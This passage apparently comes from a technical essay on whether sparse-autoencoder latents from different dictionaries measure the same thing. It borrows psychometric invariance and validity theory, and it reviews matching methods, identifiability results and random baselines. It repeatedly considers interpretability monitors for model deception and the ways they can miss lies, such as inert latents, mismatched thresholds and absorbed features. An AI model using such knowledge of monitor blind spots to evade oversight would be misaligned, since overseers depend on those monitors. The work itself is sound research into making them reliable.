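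When full invariance fails, researchers often let the questions that violate it have different loadings or intercepts in each group, and use the remaining questions to compare the groups. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed this approach, called partial invariance, in 1989. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) applied it to mood ratings from Minnesota and China, where putting both groups on a common scale required either full or partial invariance. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists several ways to find the questions that violate invariance. One uses modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if one constraint were dropped. Another is alignment, which estimates all groups together without requiring exact equality.

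Partial invariance requires deciding which questions are unbiased, and the data cannot fully determine this. For example, four questions might each have a loading of 1, and the average answers in two countries might differ by 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. If the fourth question is biased, the countries differ by 0.3 on the construct. If all four questions are equally good parts of the construct, the countries differ by the average, 0.45. If only the fourth question is sound and the other three share a bias, the difference is 0.9. Researchers usually favor the result that most of the questions support, which means assuming that those questions are unbiased.

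### Whether invariance is a prerequisite at all

Examples like this have led researchers to dispute whether they need invariance at all. In 2021 Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that its absence is an overstated problem, at least for surveys that compare the values of whole countries. One of their arguments was that when almost everyone in a country answers near the top of the scale, answers have little room to vary, so the relations between questions weaken even if people understand the questions perfectly. They also argued that researchers should judge country averages on a values index by whether they predict what they should, such as a country's level of democracy. If the averages do, they argued, a failed invariance test is no reason to discard them.

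Two groups of critics, led by Bart Meuleman and Ronald Fischer, replied that a successful prediction does not exclude bias. I find it easiest to see their point

 with an example. Suppose that people in richer countries are more willing to choose the "tolerant" answer whatever they privately think. An index of tolerance would then correlate with wealth, and with everything that goes along with wealth, even if real tolerance were the same everywhere. Welzel and colleagues answered that the invariance diagnostics have limits of their own. That is true, but it does not remove the problem of a bias that runs in the same direction as the prediction.

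Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued in 2023 that valid group comparisons do not require full, partial or approximate invariance. In the example with four questions, a researcher who frees the fourth question in effect removes it from the comparison, and so changes what is being compared. If the fourth question belongs to the construct by definition, its larger difference belongs in the result, and the average of 0.45 is correct. Statistics cannot determine whether a difference on one question is bias or a real difference in the construct.

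This argument seems right about averages, as long as the researcher says in advance which questions define the construct and why. It is less helpful when someone applies a cut-off to individuals, because Meredith's applicants still have unequal chances when errors differ between groups, however carefully the researcher has defined the construct. The argument also requires a list of questions that people can defend based on their content, and there is usually no such list for a learned direction in a network.

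### Two views of what validity is

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what it means for an instrument to be valid. In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Under this definition, correlations with other tests are at most evidence of validity, and two instruments measure the same thing if the same attribute causes the scores on both.

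Michael Kane's argument-based view applies validity to the interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Someone who wants to use a score must lay out the steps from the observed performance to the decision and support each one. The first step might go from performance on these questions to performance on all questions of that kind, the next to behaviour in everyday life, and the last to the decision. On this view, two instruments are exchangeable for a given use if every step of the argument still holds when one replaces the other.

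A third, older view holds that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers this view for claims that language models have capabilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben argues that the causal account makes strong assumptions about what exists, and that the argument-based account offers too little to define what a construct means.

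The causal definition is easier to meet for features inside a model than for capabilities or human traits, because researchers can intervene on the network. Some claims also depend on this definition. Inferring from an inactive "deception" latent that there is no deception assumes that a representation of deception exists and would have activated the latent. Claims about how many lies a monitor catches don't require this assumption.

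Kane's view fits the safety case as a whole, and the causal definition applies to the steps that concern what the model represents. In the previous section's example, the developer relied on one team's tests to trust another team's monitor. This added a step to the argument, that one "deception" component can replace the other for this use. A high correlation between the two would support the claim that they rank texts similarly, but it would not justify reusing the first team's alarm threshold. To do that, the developer would need to compare the components' zero points, scales and errors on the texts that the monitor will see.

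## What theory says about sameness between two latents

Psychologists can compare two questionnaires only by their scores. Someone comparing two latents can also look at the direction each adds to the reconstruction and at what the model does when that latent is removed. Suvorikova and colleagues define one similarity for directions, one for activations and one for effects on the output, and work out how the three are related. They do not address agreement between verbal explanations.

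### Direction, activation and effect

Take latent j from one dictionary and latent k from another, where both SAEs reconstruct activation vectors x from the same place in the same model. Give every decoder direction length one and rescale the activations to compensate. The decoder similarity is then the cosine between the two directions:

s_dec(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

The activation similarity asks whether the latents are active on the same inputs, and in the same proportions:

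s_act(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] × E[hₖ²])

Here E is the average over a chosen collection of text. The result lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative. The formula does not subtract the means, so it is a cosine rather than a correlation, and unrelated latents score above zero. If two latents switch on independently, always at the same strength, and each is on for a share p of the tokens, their similarity is p, which is 0.01 for latents active on 1% of tokens and 0.5 for latents active on half of them. A fixed cut-off is therefore easier for common latents to pass than for rare ones.

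For the causal similarity, let F be the map from the activation vector to some output of interest, such as the logits, the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token. Removing latent j's contribution changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F(x − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(x)

and the similarity compares these changes input by input:

s_caus(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² × E‖eₖ‖²)

It runs from −1, for exactly opposite effects, to 1.

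### Perfect reconstruction with conflicting similarities

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. Suppose that every activation vector is x = zg, where g is a fixed unit vector and z is a varying strength. A dictionary can reconstruct these vectors perfectly with two latents that both point along g, a low latent that is active when z is at most 2 and a high latent that is active when z is above 2. Exactly one of them is active on any input, and it contributes zg. If two dictionaries each consist of this pair, the low latent of the first and the high latent of the second have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Matching by direction alone therefore cannot determine which latents correspond.

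An ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce this exact pair, because its output cannot rise with z and then fall back to zero along a single line. But a more realistic version is easy to build. Let x = zg + uv, where v is a unit vector at right angles to g, u is 1 for English text and 0 for French, and z never exceeds 10. Then the activations

h₁ = ReLU(g·x + 10 v·x − 10) and h₂ = ReLU(g·x − 10 v·x)

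give one latent that equals z in English and is silent in French, and another that does the reverse. Both have decoder direction g, and a third latent along v supplies the rest of x. Reconstruction is again perfect. A team that tested only the English latent would learn nothing about French from the fact that the two directions are identical.

The two similarity measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Let x = z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal, and suppose one latent represents g₁ and another represents g₂. Both latents have activation z on every input, so their activation similarity is 1 while their decoder similarity is 0. A sparsity penalty would push training to merge such a pair, but two latents that usually activate together can come close to these values.

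### How effects depend on activations and directions

The causal similarity has a simple form when the output is a linear function of the activation vector, F(x) = Wx + b. Removing latent j then changes the output by

eⱼ = −hⱼ W dⱼ

The activation hⱼ varies with the input, but W dⱼ does not, so it can come out of the averages:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] = E[hⱼhₖ] × (W dⱼ · W dₖ)

E‖eⱼ‖² = E[hⱼ²] × ‖W dⱼ‖²

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the two squared sizes gives

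s_caus(j, k) = s_act(j, k) × cos(W dⱼ, W dₖ)

Causal similarity is thus activation similarity times the cosine of the directions after the readout has transformed them, so its magnitude cannot exceed that of activation similarity. The English and French latents above would have a causal similarity of 0 even if both pushed the model towards the same next word, because they never do so on the same input. Comparing the effects of latents regardless of when they occur would require a different measure.

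The original decoder cosine does not appear in the formula at all, and W can change it a great deal. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example with two nearly parallel directions, each made of a large shared part and a small part that differs in sign:

dⱼ ∝ u + 0.1v  dₖ ∝ u − 0.1v

Suppose two latents have decoder directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are unit vectors at right angles. Their cosine is 0.98, above the 0.95 at which factor analysts would count two factors as equal. If the readout ignores u and passes on only v, the two latents have exactly opposite effects on the output. If it passes on u a tenth as strongly as v, the transformed directions are at right angles, and if it passes on u a fifth as strongly, their cosine is 0.6. So a high decoder cosine is badly misleading only when the output hardly depends on what the directions share. This can happen when later layers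 read only some of the directions, and a team can check for it by measuring the latents' effects.

Most of a language model is nonlinear, and there the product formula is only a first-order approximation. Suvorikova and colleagues bound its error using the curvature of F along the whole path from x to x with the latent removed, because the curvature at x alone is not enough. For example, F(z) = z + Kz³ has slope 1 and no curvature at zero, but moving from 0 to −1 changes it by −1 − K, and K can be any number. An estimate based on the gradient at the starting point can therefore be far from the true effect of switching off a strongly active latent.

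### A transport plan between two dictionaries

One-to-one matching cannot represent a latent that corresponds to several others. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution of mass into another with the least total movement. The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, E[hⱼ²], divided by the total for its dictionary. Since directions have length one, this reflects how much the latent contributes to reconstructions. Call the weights aⱼ in the first dictionary and bₖ in the second.
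2. Give each pair of latents a cost, cⱼₖ = 2(1 − s). With activation similarity, the cost is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for latents that are never active together.
3. Fill in a table P with a row for each latent of the first dictionary and a column for each latent of the second. Row j must sum to aⱼ and column k to bₖ. Among all such tables, choose the one that minimises Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε·KL(P ‖ ab). The first term is the total cost. The second penalises tables that stray from simply spreading mass in proportion to the weights, and it makes the solution unique and quick to compute.
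4. Read off the results. The total cost measures how far apart the dictionaries are, Pⱼₖ/aⱼ is the fraction of latent j's mass that goes to latent k, and Pⱼₖ/bₖ is the fraction of latent k's mass that comes from latent j.

The user has to choose ε. A small ε gives a table close to the lowest-cost one but makes the result sensitive to errors in the estimated costs. In the worst case, an error of δ in the costs can shift a share δ/ε of the total mass into or out of a given set of cells, so with ε = 0.1 an error of 0.02 could move a fifth of the mass. A large ε spreads mass so widely that even a dictionary no longer maps cleanly onto itself.

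The weights matter more for safety work because a latent with weight 0.0001 can add at most 0.0002 to the total cost. Two dictionaries could therefore look close overall even if one entirely lacked a latent for some rare and dangerous behaviour. The table's separate average cost for each latent is the number to check in such a case, but it may be hard to estimate. Suvorikova and colleagues provide confidence intervals, but in one of their simulations the intervals covered the true value much less often than the intended 95%, because a few rare documents had a large influence on the estimates.

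### Splitting and absorption

A latent splits when a second dictionary replaces it with several narrower ones. Suppose two children have the same direction and activation as the parent, but each is active on only its own part of the inputs. If the first child accounts for 64% of the parent's squared activation and the second for 36%, their activation similarities to the parent are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. A matching rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would pair the parent with the first child and classify the second as new. With a cut-off of 0.9, it would find no match. The transport table correctly describes the split by dividing the parent's mass 64 to 36 between the children and taking each child's entire mass from the parent.

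The cost, however, is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the children's activations add up exactly to the parent's and no information has been lost. Dictionaries that differ only in how finely they divide a feature therefore get a positive distance, and one cannot tell from the total whether information has really been lost.

For absorption, return to the "lion" example. In the first dictionary, the general latent for words beginning with L and the specific "lion" latent are both active on "lion". The second dictionary switches its general latent off there, and uses a single latent for the combined contribution. Let φ be the share of the general latent's squared activation that falls on "lion", and let both latents be equally strong there. With φ = 0.2, the comparison looks like this:

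| | General latent in the second dictionary | Absorbing "lion" latent |
|---|---|---|
| General latent in the first | Direction 1, activation 0.89 | Direction 0.71, activation 0.45 |
| "Lion" latent in the first | Direction 0, activation 0 | Direction 0.71, activation 1 |

The two general latents have identical directions, so comparing only directions would not reveal that one of them misses every "lion". The two "lion" latents have identical activations, although half of what the second one contributes is the general feature. As ε shrinks to zero, the transport table assigns 80% of the first general latent's mass to the second general latent and 20% to the absorbing latent, so the fraction equals φ.

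Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. In this example, the penalty for each unit of activation on "lion" is 2 with the two separate latents and √2 with the merged latent, for the same reconstruction. SAE training can therefore favor the dictionary whose general latent doesn't activate on "lion".

Suvorikova and colleagues prove the result about φ only for these four latents in isolation, whereas in a full dictionary all latents compete for the same mass. The result also holds for costs based on activation but can reverse for costs based on effects. Suppose that the general feature raises some output, the specific feature lowers it by the same amount per unit, and the general one is twice as strong on "lion". The absorbing latent then raises the output, while the original "lion" latent lowers it. With the same dictionaries but costs based on effects, the lowest-cost table moves as much of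 the "lion" latent's mass as possible to the second dictionary's general latent, even though the two are never active together.

### "Mom, dad, my"

The same paper applies the method to TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The researchers trained five SAEs with 64 latents each, varying only the seed. Latent 21 from one run and latent 13 from another both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens, so a person reading those tokens would probably give both latents the same name. On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass goes to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass.

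Both percentages come from the same table entry, divided by each latent's weight in turn. Their ratio shows that latent 21 has about 55% of latent 13's weight, so it could not have supplied more than about that share, however good the match. The percentages suggest that latent 13 is active on more words, including nearly all of those that activate latent 21, but they do not establish this. Latent 13 would also have more weight if it were active on exactly the same words, only more strongly.

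The 98.75% also does not show by itself that the latents are alike. Each row of the table must assign all of its mass, so the fractions add up to 100% even for a latent with no real counterpart. Only the cost of the pair can show whether the match is good. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define a stricter fraction that counts only the mass assigned to partners below a chosen cost. They also warn that the fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or equal effects on the output, and the same two SAEs can yield a different table on stories about another topic.

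### The two ladders, applied to latents

The three similarities are cosines, which ignore differences of scale. Psychometricians would say that they address whether two instruments measure one construct, and leave open whether their scores are interchangeable. To ask the second question about latents, it helps to write a latent's activation in the form of the factor model, with a cut at zero:

h = max(0, m + a·t + e)

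Here t is how strongly the feature is present in an input, a is the slope, and e is everything else that affects the latent. Without error, the latent starts to activate at t = −m/a, which I'll call

 its threshold. This is a simplification, and it fits some SAEs badly. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, a latent is active only if it beats enough of the others, so its threshold changes from input to input.

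The slope has no meaning until someone fixes the unit. If every latent's direction has length one, its activation measures how far it moves the activation vector, so slopes are comparable for two SAEs trained at the same location in the same model. This convention does not help across models, or even across layers, because typical vectors may have very different lengths. In those cases, a researcher could choose units that give both latents the same average activation on some reference texts. But this assumes that the feature is equally present for both models in those texts, which the comparison was partly meant to test.

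Rescaling a latent changes its nonzero activations but leaves zero at zero, so researchers can check whether two latents activate on the same inputs before agreeing on a unit. In questionnaires, by contrast, both the unit and the zero point are conventions.

| Psychometric level | For two latents on the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Congeneric | The same feature drives both activations, perhaps with different slopes and thresholds |
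| Tau-equivalent | In a common unit, each input has the same expected activation on both |
| Parallel | The leftover variation is also equally large, so that one alarm level works for both |

The cut at zero brings the last two levels closer together. For an input exactly at the threshold, m + a·t is zero, so only the error can activate the latent. If the error is normal, the average activation is 0.2 when its standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.4 when it is 1. Two latents with the same slope and threshold but unequal errors therefore have different expected activations near the threshold, where a monitor's classification is most uncertain.

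None of the cosines would reliably reveal a failure at these levels. Suppose t has a standard normal distribution and two latents track it without error, with the same direction and slope, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.68. The first latent is active on 15.9% of inputs and the second on 2.3%, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever its latent is active would raise about seven times as many alarms with the first. If both thresholds are instead 1 and the slopes are 1 and 10, both similarities are 1, but an alarm level set for one latent would be wrong for the other.

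The ladder for populations applies when we compare one latent across two kinds of text, or a latent with its counterpart in another model. Configural invariance would mean that the same feature drives the activation in both settings, metric invariance that the slope is also the same, and scalar invariance that the threshold is too. Using the same SAE on both kinds of text does not guarantee any of these. The encoder always computes h from x the same way, but the model may represent the feature more weakly in one kind of text, or other features in that text may contribute to the latent's activation.

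### Existing attempts to carry the levels over

Mechanistic Validity, whose taxonomy dates from May 2026, evaluates claims that some component of a network carries out some computation. Its *F07 — Measurement Invariance* adopts the configural, metric and scalar levels, with an intercept and a loading for each group as in the factor model. It applies them to the faithfulness of circuits, not to latents. Faithfulness is roughly how well a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on a task, and the groups are tasks or sets of prompts. The worry is that a faithfulness of 0.85 might be easier to reach on one task than on another.

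In practice the page relies largely on rank correlations. If circuits keep nearly the same order across groups, with a correlation above 0.9, it counts this as strong invariance and treats comparisons between groups as valid. Between 0.7 and 0.9, it treats only comparisons of order as valid. This rule does not match the levels of invariance it is meant to test. If one task added 0.1 to every circuit's score, the rank correlation would still be 1, but any comparison of scores between the two tasks would be off by 0.1. The page also calls for testing whether individual prompts behave differently between groups, which comes closer to testing intercepts and would be more useful for latents.

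Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires invariance testing for any claim that a mechanism generalises across models. For example, a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 Small should do better than chance on another model, such as Pythia-160M. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that the classifier measures on the same scale in both models. The criterion also counts a score as stable across prompt templates if a significance test finds no difference at the 5% level. With few prompts, the test will miss even large differences, so small studies pass more easily.

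Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) had earlier written in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that measurement invariance methods centre on statistical models such as confirmatory factor analysis and "cannot be applied directly to NNs". Their own measures instead quantify how much a network's activations change when someone rotates, shifts or rescales an image.

The standard procedure for testing invariance, factor analysis, does need several indicators of each construct, related to it roughly linearly, whereas a single latent is one indicator and is zero on most inputs. But Meredith's definition of invariance compares scores at equal levels of the construct and does not depend on factor analysis. A researcher who can write texts with a known level of the feature can test invariance directly, for example by translating a set of lies and checking whether the latent is active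 equally often and equally strongly in both languages. The researcher must then show that the translated lies are equivalent to the originals, which no statistical model can settle.

### When there is only one dictionary to find

Agreement between two dictionaries would be easier to interpret if theory guaranteed that only one dictionary fits the data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied the ideal case, in which every data point is exactly y = Aα. The columns of A are the true directions, and the code α has at most k nonzero entries out of m. The data cannot determine the order or scale of the columns, because adjusting the codes can cancel a change to either. They call the coding unique if the data determine everything else about A and the codes, and they prove that it is unique under two conditions.

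One condition is that no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same data point. This fails, for example, if k = 2 and the dictionary contains d₁, d₂ and d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2, because activating d₁ and d₂ equally can give the same data point as activating d₃ alone. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the condition in terms of the dictionary's "spark", the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, which must exceed 2k. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can expect to check the condition exactly for a large dictionary.

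The other condition is that the codes in the data are varied enough. Having k + 1 randomly drawn codes for every possible set of k active columns is sufficient. With 16 columns and 3 active at a time, that is 2,240 data points. With 4,096 columns and 40 active, a small SAE by current standards, it is about 10⁹⁸. Far fewer may be enough, but no real text contains most of the combinations. Absorption shows what can go wrong without enough variety. "Lion" always occurs with the general feature "begins with L", and always in the same proportion, so the data fit a separate "lion" direction and one merged with "begins with L" equally well.

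Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply this theorem to TopK SAEs. If reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and the encoder recovers every sparse code from its own reconstruction, then any two such SAEs must learn the same directions up to order and scale. They argue that training pushes an SAE towards meeting these requirements. It does, but SAEs on real language models still leave a good part of the activation unexplained. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the dictionary is unique up to an error that depends on the noise. This extension helps if the SAE misses little, but helps much less if the SAE misses a substantial part of what the model represents.

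In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define an SAE design as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same directions and the same activations, up to order and sign. They prove that having the same directions does not guarantee the same activations. For some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that uses the same directions and reconstructs equally well, but activates different latents on some inputs. Two teams could therefore have identical decoders and still get different readings from their monitors.

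They also prove a positive result, under conditions that one can at least estimate from data. Reconstruction error must be low, and the latents active on any one input, or on any two inputs combined, must have nearly orthogonal directions. The combinations of active latents must also vary enough that no two latents always occur together. The difference between two such SAEs then goes to zero as reconstruction error does.

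Results on real activations are mixed. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds and paired their latents by direction. For standard TopK SAEs, the average cosine was 0.81, but the sets of latents active on an input overlapped by only 40%, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 63%, but adding a penalty based on the theorem to keep co-active directions apart lowered it to 53%. A more powerful encoder made results on artificial data almost perfectly reproducible, but on Pythia it lowered the overlap to 38%, despite giving the best reconstruction. The researchers suspect that training fails to find the right solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, 2025) also finds that training can get stuck in spurious solutions,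 and extends the analysis to transcoders and crosscoders.

### Agreement is an easier question than truth

All these theorems assume that there is a true dictionary, or at least that two runs of one method face the same well-posed problem. Nobody has the true dictionary for a language model, but two learned dictionaries can always be compared, which is why Nelson and colleagues define identifiability through agreement between runs. They call identifiability a prerequisite for recovering the true dictionary, because two runs that give different answers cannot both have found it. But runs can also agree without having found it. If absorption lowers the training loss, every run may absorb "lion" in the same way, and all of them will learn the same general latent that fails to fire on "lion".

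Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for different methods in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They write that whether SAEs, probes and alignment search arrive at equivalent representations is "arguably more tractable" than whether any of them recovers the true factors. Equivalence does seem easier to test, but the uniqueness theorems above cover sparse dictionaries fitted to the same data. A linear probe is not a sparse dictionary, so the theorems do not predict that a probe and an SAE will agree.

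Joshi and colleagues also doubt that a single true list is the right target. They think evidence identifies a class of descriptions that the available tests cannot tell apart, and that new kinds of test can narrow the class. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. This weakens the claim that two different dictionaries cannot both be right. If one dictionary has a parent latent and another has its two children instead, the lists differ, but both describe the same activations without error.

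How narrow the class must be depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a particular piece of a model's knowledge requires identifying individual latents, while steering may need only the right group of them. For a yes-or-no classifier, any invertible linear remixing of the representation is acceptable, because it preserves whether a straight boundary can separate the two classes. A lie detector trained on all the latents of an SAE could therefore be retrained on a second SAE that mixes them differently. The second SAE might not work for a monitor that reads only one latent labelled "deception", because that latent might have no counterpart there.

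## Experiments where the true features are known or absent

Every latent in one dictionary has a nearest match in another, even if the two dictionaries have nothing in common. A similarity score therefore means little without a null distribution, the range of scores that the same search produces among unrelated latents. Researchers can calculate this distribution, or repeat the comparison on a dictionary or model that has learned nothing. They can also generate data from features they choose and check directly whether a match is correct.

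### How alike unrelated latents look

Suppose a researcher takes one decoder direction and searches for the closest match among F random directions, spread evenly over a space with d dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a geometric bound that helps here. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of τ or more with a fixed one is at most exp(−dτ²/2), so the expected number of matches at that level is at most F × exp(−dτ²/2). Setting this to 1 gives a rough chance level:

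τ = √(2 ln F / d)

The chance level is about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions and about 0.36 for 64 latents in 64 dimensions. Both figures are slightly high because they come from an upper bound; the average best match is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The chance level also rises when the search is less constrained, as it did when psychologists rotated factors towards a target. Searching two whole dictionaries of F latents each for the most similar pair means choosing from F² pairs, which multiplies the level by √2.

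This chance level is too low for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. An SAE places its latents where the variation is, so even unrelated latents resemble each other because they point partly towards the same few directions. A rough correction replaces d with an effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. If activations with 768 entries vary as though they had only 100 equally important dimensions, the chance level for 16,384 latents rises from 0.16 to 0.44. A cosine of 0.4, which the uncorrected standard would rule out as luck, could then arise by chance.

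A stricter baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues used such directions for a different test. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE explained 43% of the variance when its decoder directions were fixed at evenly spread random values, and 57% when they were fixed at covariance-matched random ones. A researcher who matches two trained dictionaries could also report how well each one matches a covariance-matched random dictionary.

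Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained, decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting values a tenth of the way through training, when reconstruction was already close to its final quality. If two SAEs start with the same decoder direction and training moves each copy independently to a cosine of 0.8 with the original, the two copies will have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other.

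### SAEs with random parts

A formula for cosines does not tell us how well a random latent would do on other tests, such as predicting a concept or changing the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues measured this by training SAEs in which one part stayed random. These are their results for one design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of predicting a concept from one latent | Causal editing score |
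|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concepts included sentiment, language and profession, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Random directions did nearly as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. The SAEs were just as hard to tell apart by their labels. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one that had to stay near its random start.

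The editing results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. Each edit is meant to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, and the score averages the success on both. An edit that changed nothing would therefore score about 0.5, so the 0.55 for random decoder directions is a poor result. At layer 19 every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the comparison there is uninformative.

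The SAE in the second row also isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a learned component of 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 when the directions couldn't move. A modest learned component therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over fixed directions.

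Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for concept prediction and in 20 of 30 for editing. The trained SAEs therefore do learn something, but a single latent that predicts "deception" with an accuracy of 0.7 is weak evidence of a learned feature, and finding such a latent in each of two dictionaries adds little evidence.

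### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. One version kept the trained token embeddings, and another replaced those too. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and tried to use it to recognise the tokens that activated the latent.

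In many settings the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes. They failed only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random vector. This suggests that the high scores come from latents for individual words, which an SAE can learn because even a random network maps the same word to similar activations each time. For example, one latent from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" in texts about sports shoes, tennis coaches and medical equipment.

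Heap and colleagues could separate trained models from random ones with a simple measure of how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while latents from random models mostly stayed with one or a few tokens. The researchers therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. But their result means that two methods could agree on a latent for the word "lie" in a model that has learned nothing about lying.

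Both studies tested scores on individual dictionaries, but the same controls would work for matches. If two SAEs trained on a randomised model match as often as two trained on the real one, the match rate reflects the text and the method. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) include this kind of check in their suggested guidelines for auditors: run the method on a null baseline and verify that its results get worse.

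### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

When researchers plant the features themselves, they can count how many an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which spreads a fixed number of activations over a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8, compared with a chance level of 0.40.

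In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred in about three of every million inputs and the most common in six of every hundred. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. Two such SAEs could therefore match well even though both lack the same rare features.

### Matched latents that never activate

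Finding the right direction is also not enough to show that a latent detects the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, used a tiny network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 and dropping 10. The audit trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. It then presented each feature alone in 500 inputs and called a match "causally inert" if the matched latent was not active on any of them. Switching off such a latent changes nothing because it is already at zero, and a monitor that reads it would miss the feature in all 500 inputs.

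According to the abstract, up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a deliberately degraded SAE and 9% in a well-trained one. The first figure needs correcting. It is 17 of all 22 best matches, whatever their cosine, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 bar. Most of the others were not recovered in the first place. Chance matters here too, because 8 dimensions leave little room. By my calculation,

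A set of 128 evenly spread random directions would meet the threshold for about 11% of features, and SAEs with the degraded setting also met it for 11% on average.

A second run with stricter control of numerical randomness gives a fairer comparison. In this run, the degraded setting recovered 18 features, 3 of them inert (17%), and the well-trained SAE recovered all 22, 2 of them inert (9%). Those 2 had near-perfect cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but were inert because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for both. An SAE latent cannot have a negative activation, so it was active for only one feature of the pair. The other feature counted as recovered only because the matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine. Matching latents by absolute cosine can produce this error, and keeping the sign avoids it.

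An "inert" latent's direction can still affect the output. In the audit, pushing activations along the latent's direction with the sign reversed raised the output for one silent feature 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. The same match would therefore be excellent for steering despite being useless for monitoring.

The audit also included a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using prompts for 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, to compute a difference-of-means direction for each. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert latents among such matches could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. One latent was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. The audit does not establish whether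 this latent has several meanings or whether the concept directions share something irrelevant, such as the style of the prompts. Either way, a cosine of 0.5 with the astronomy direction is weak evidence that this latent represents astronomy, although it is three times the chance level for evenly spread directions.

### Gaps in a first-letter latent

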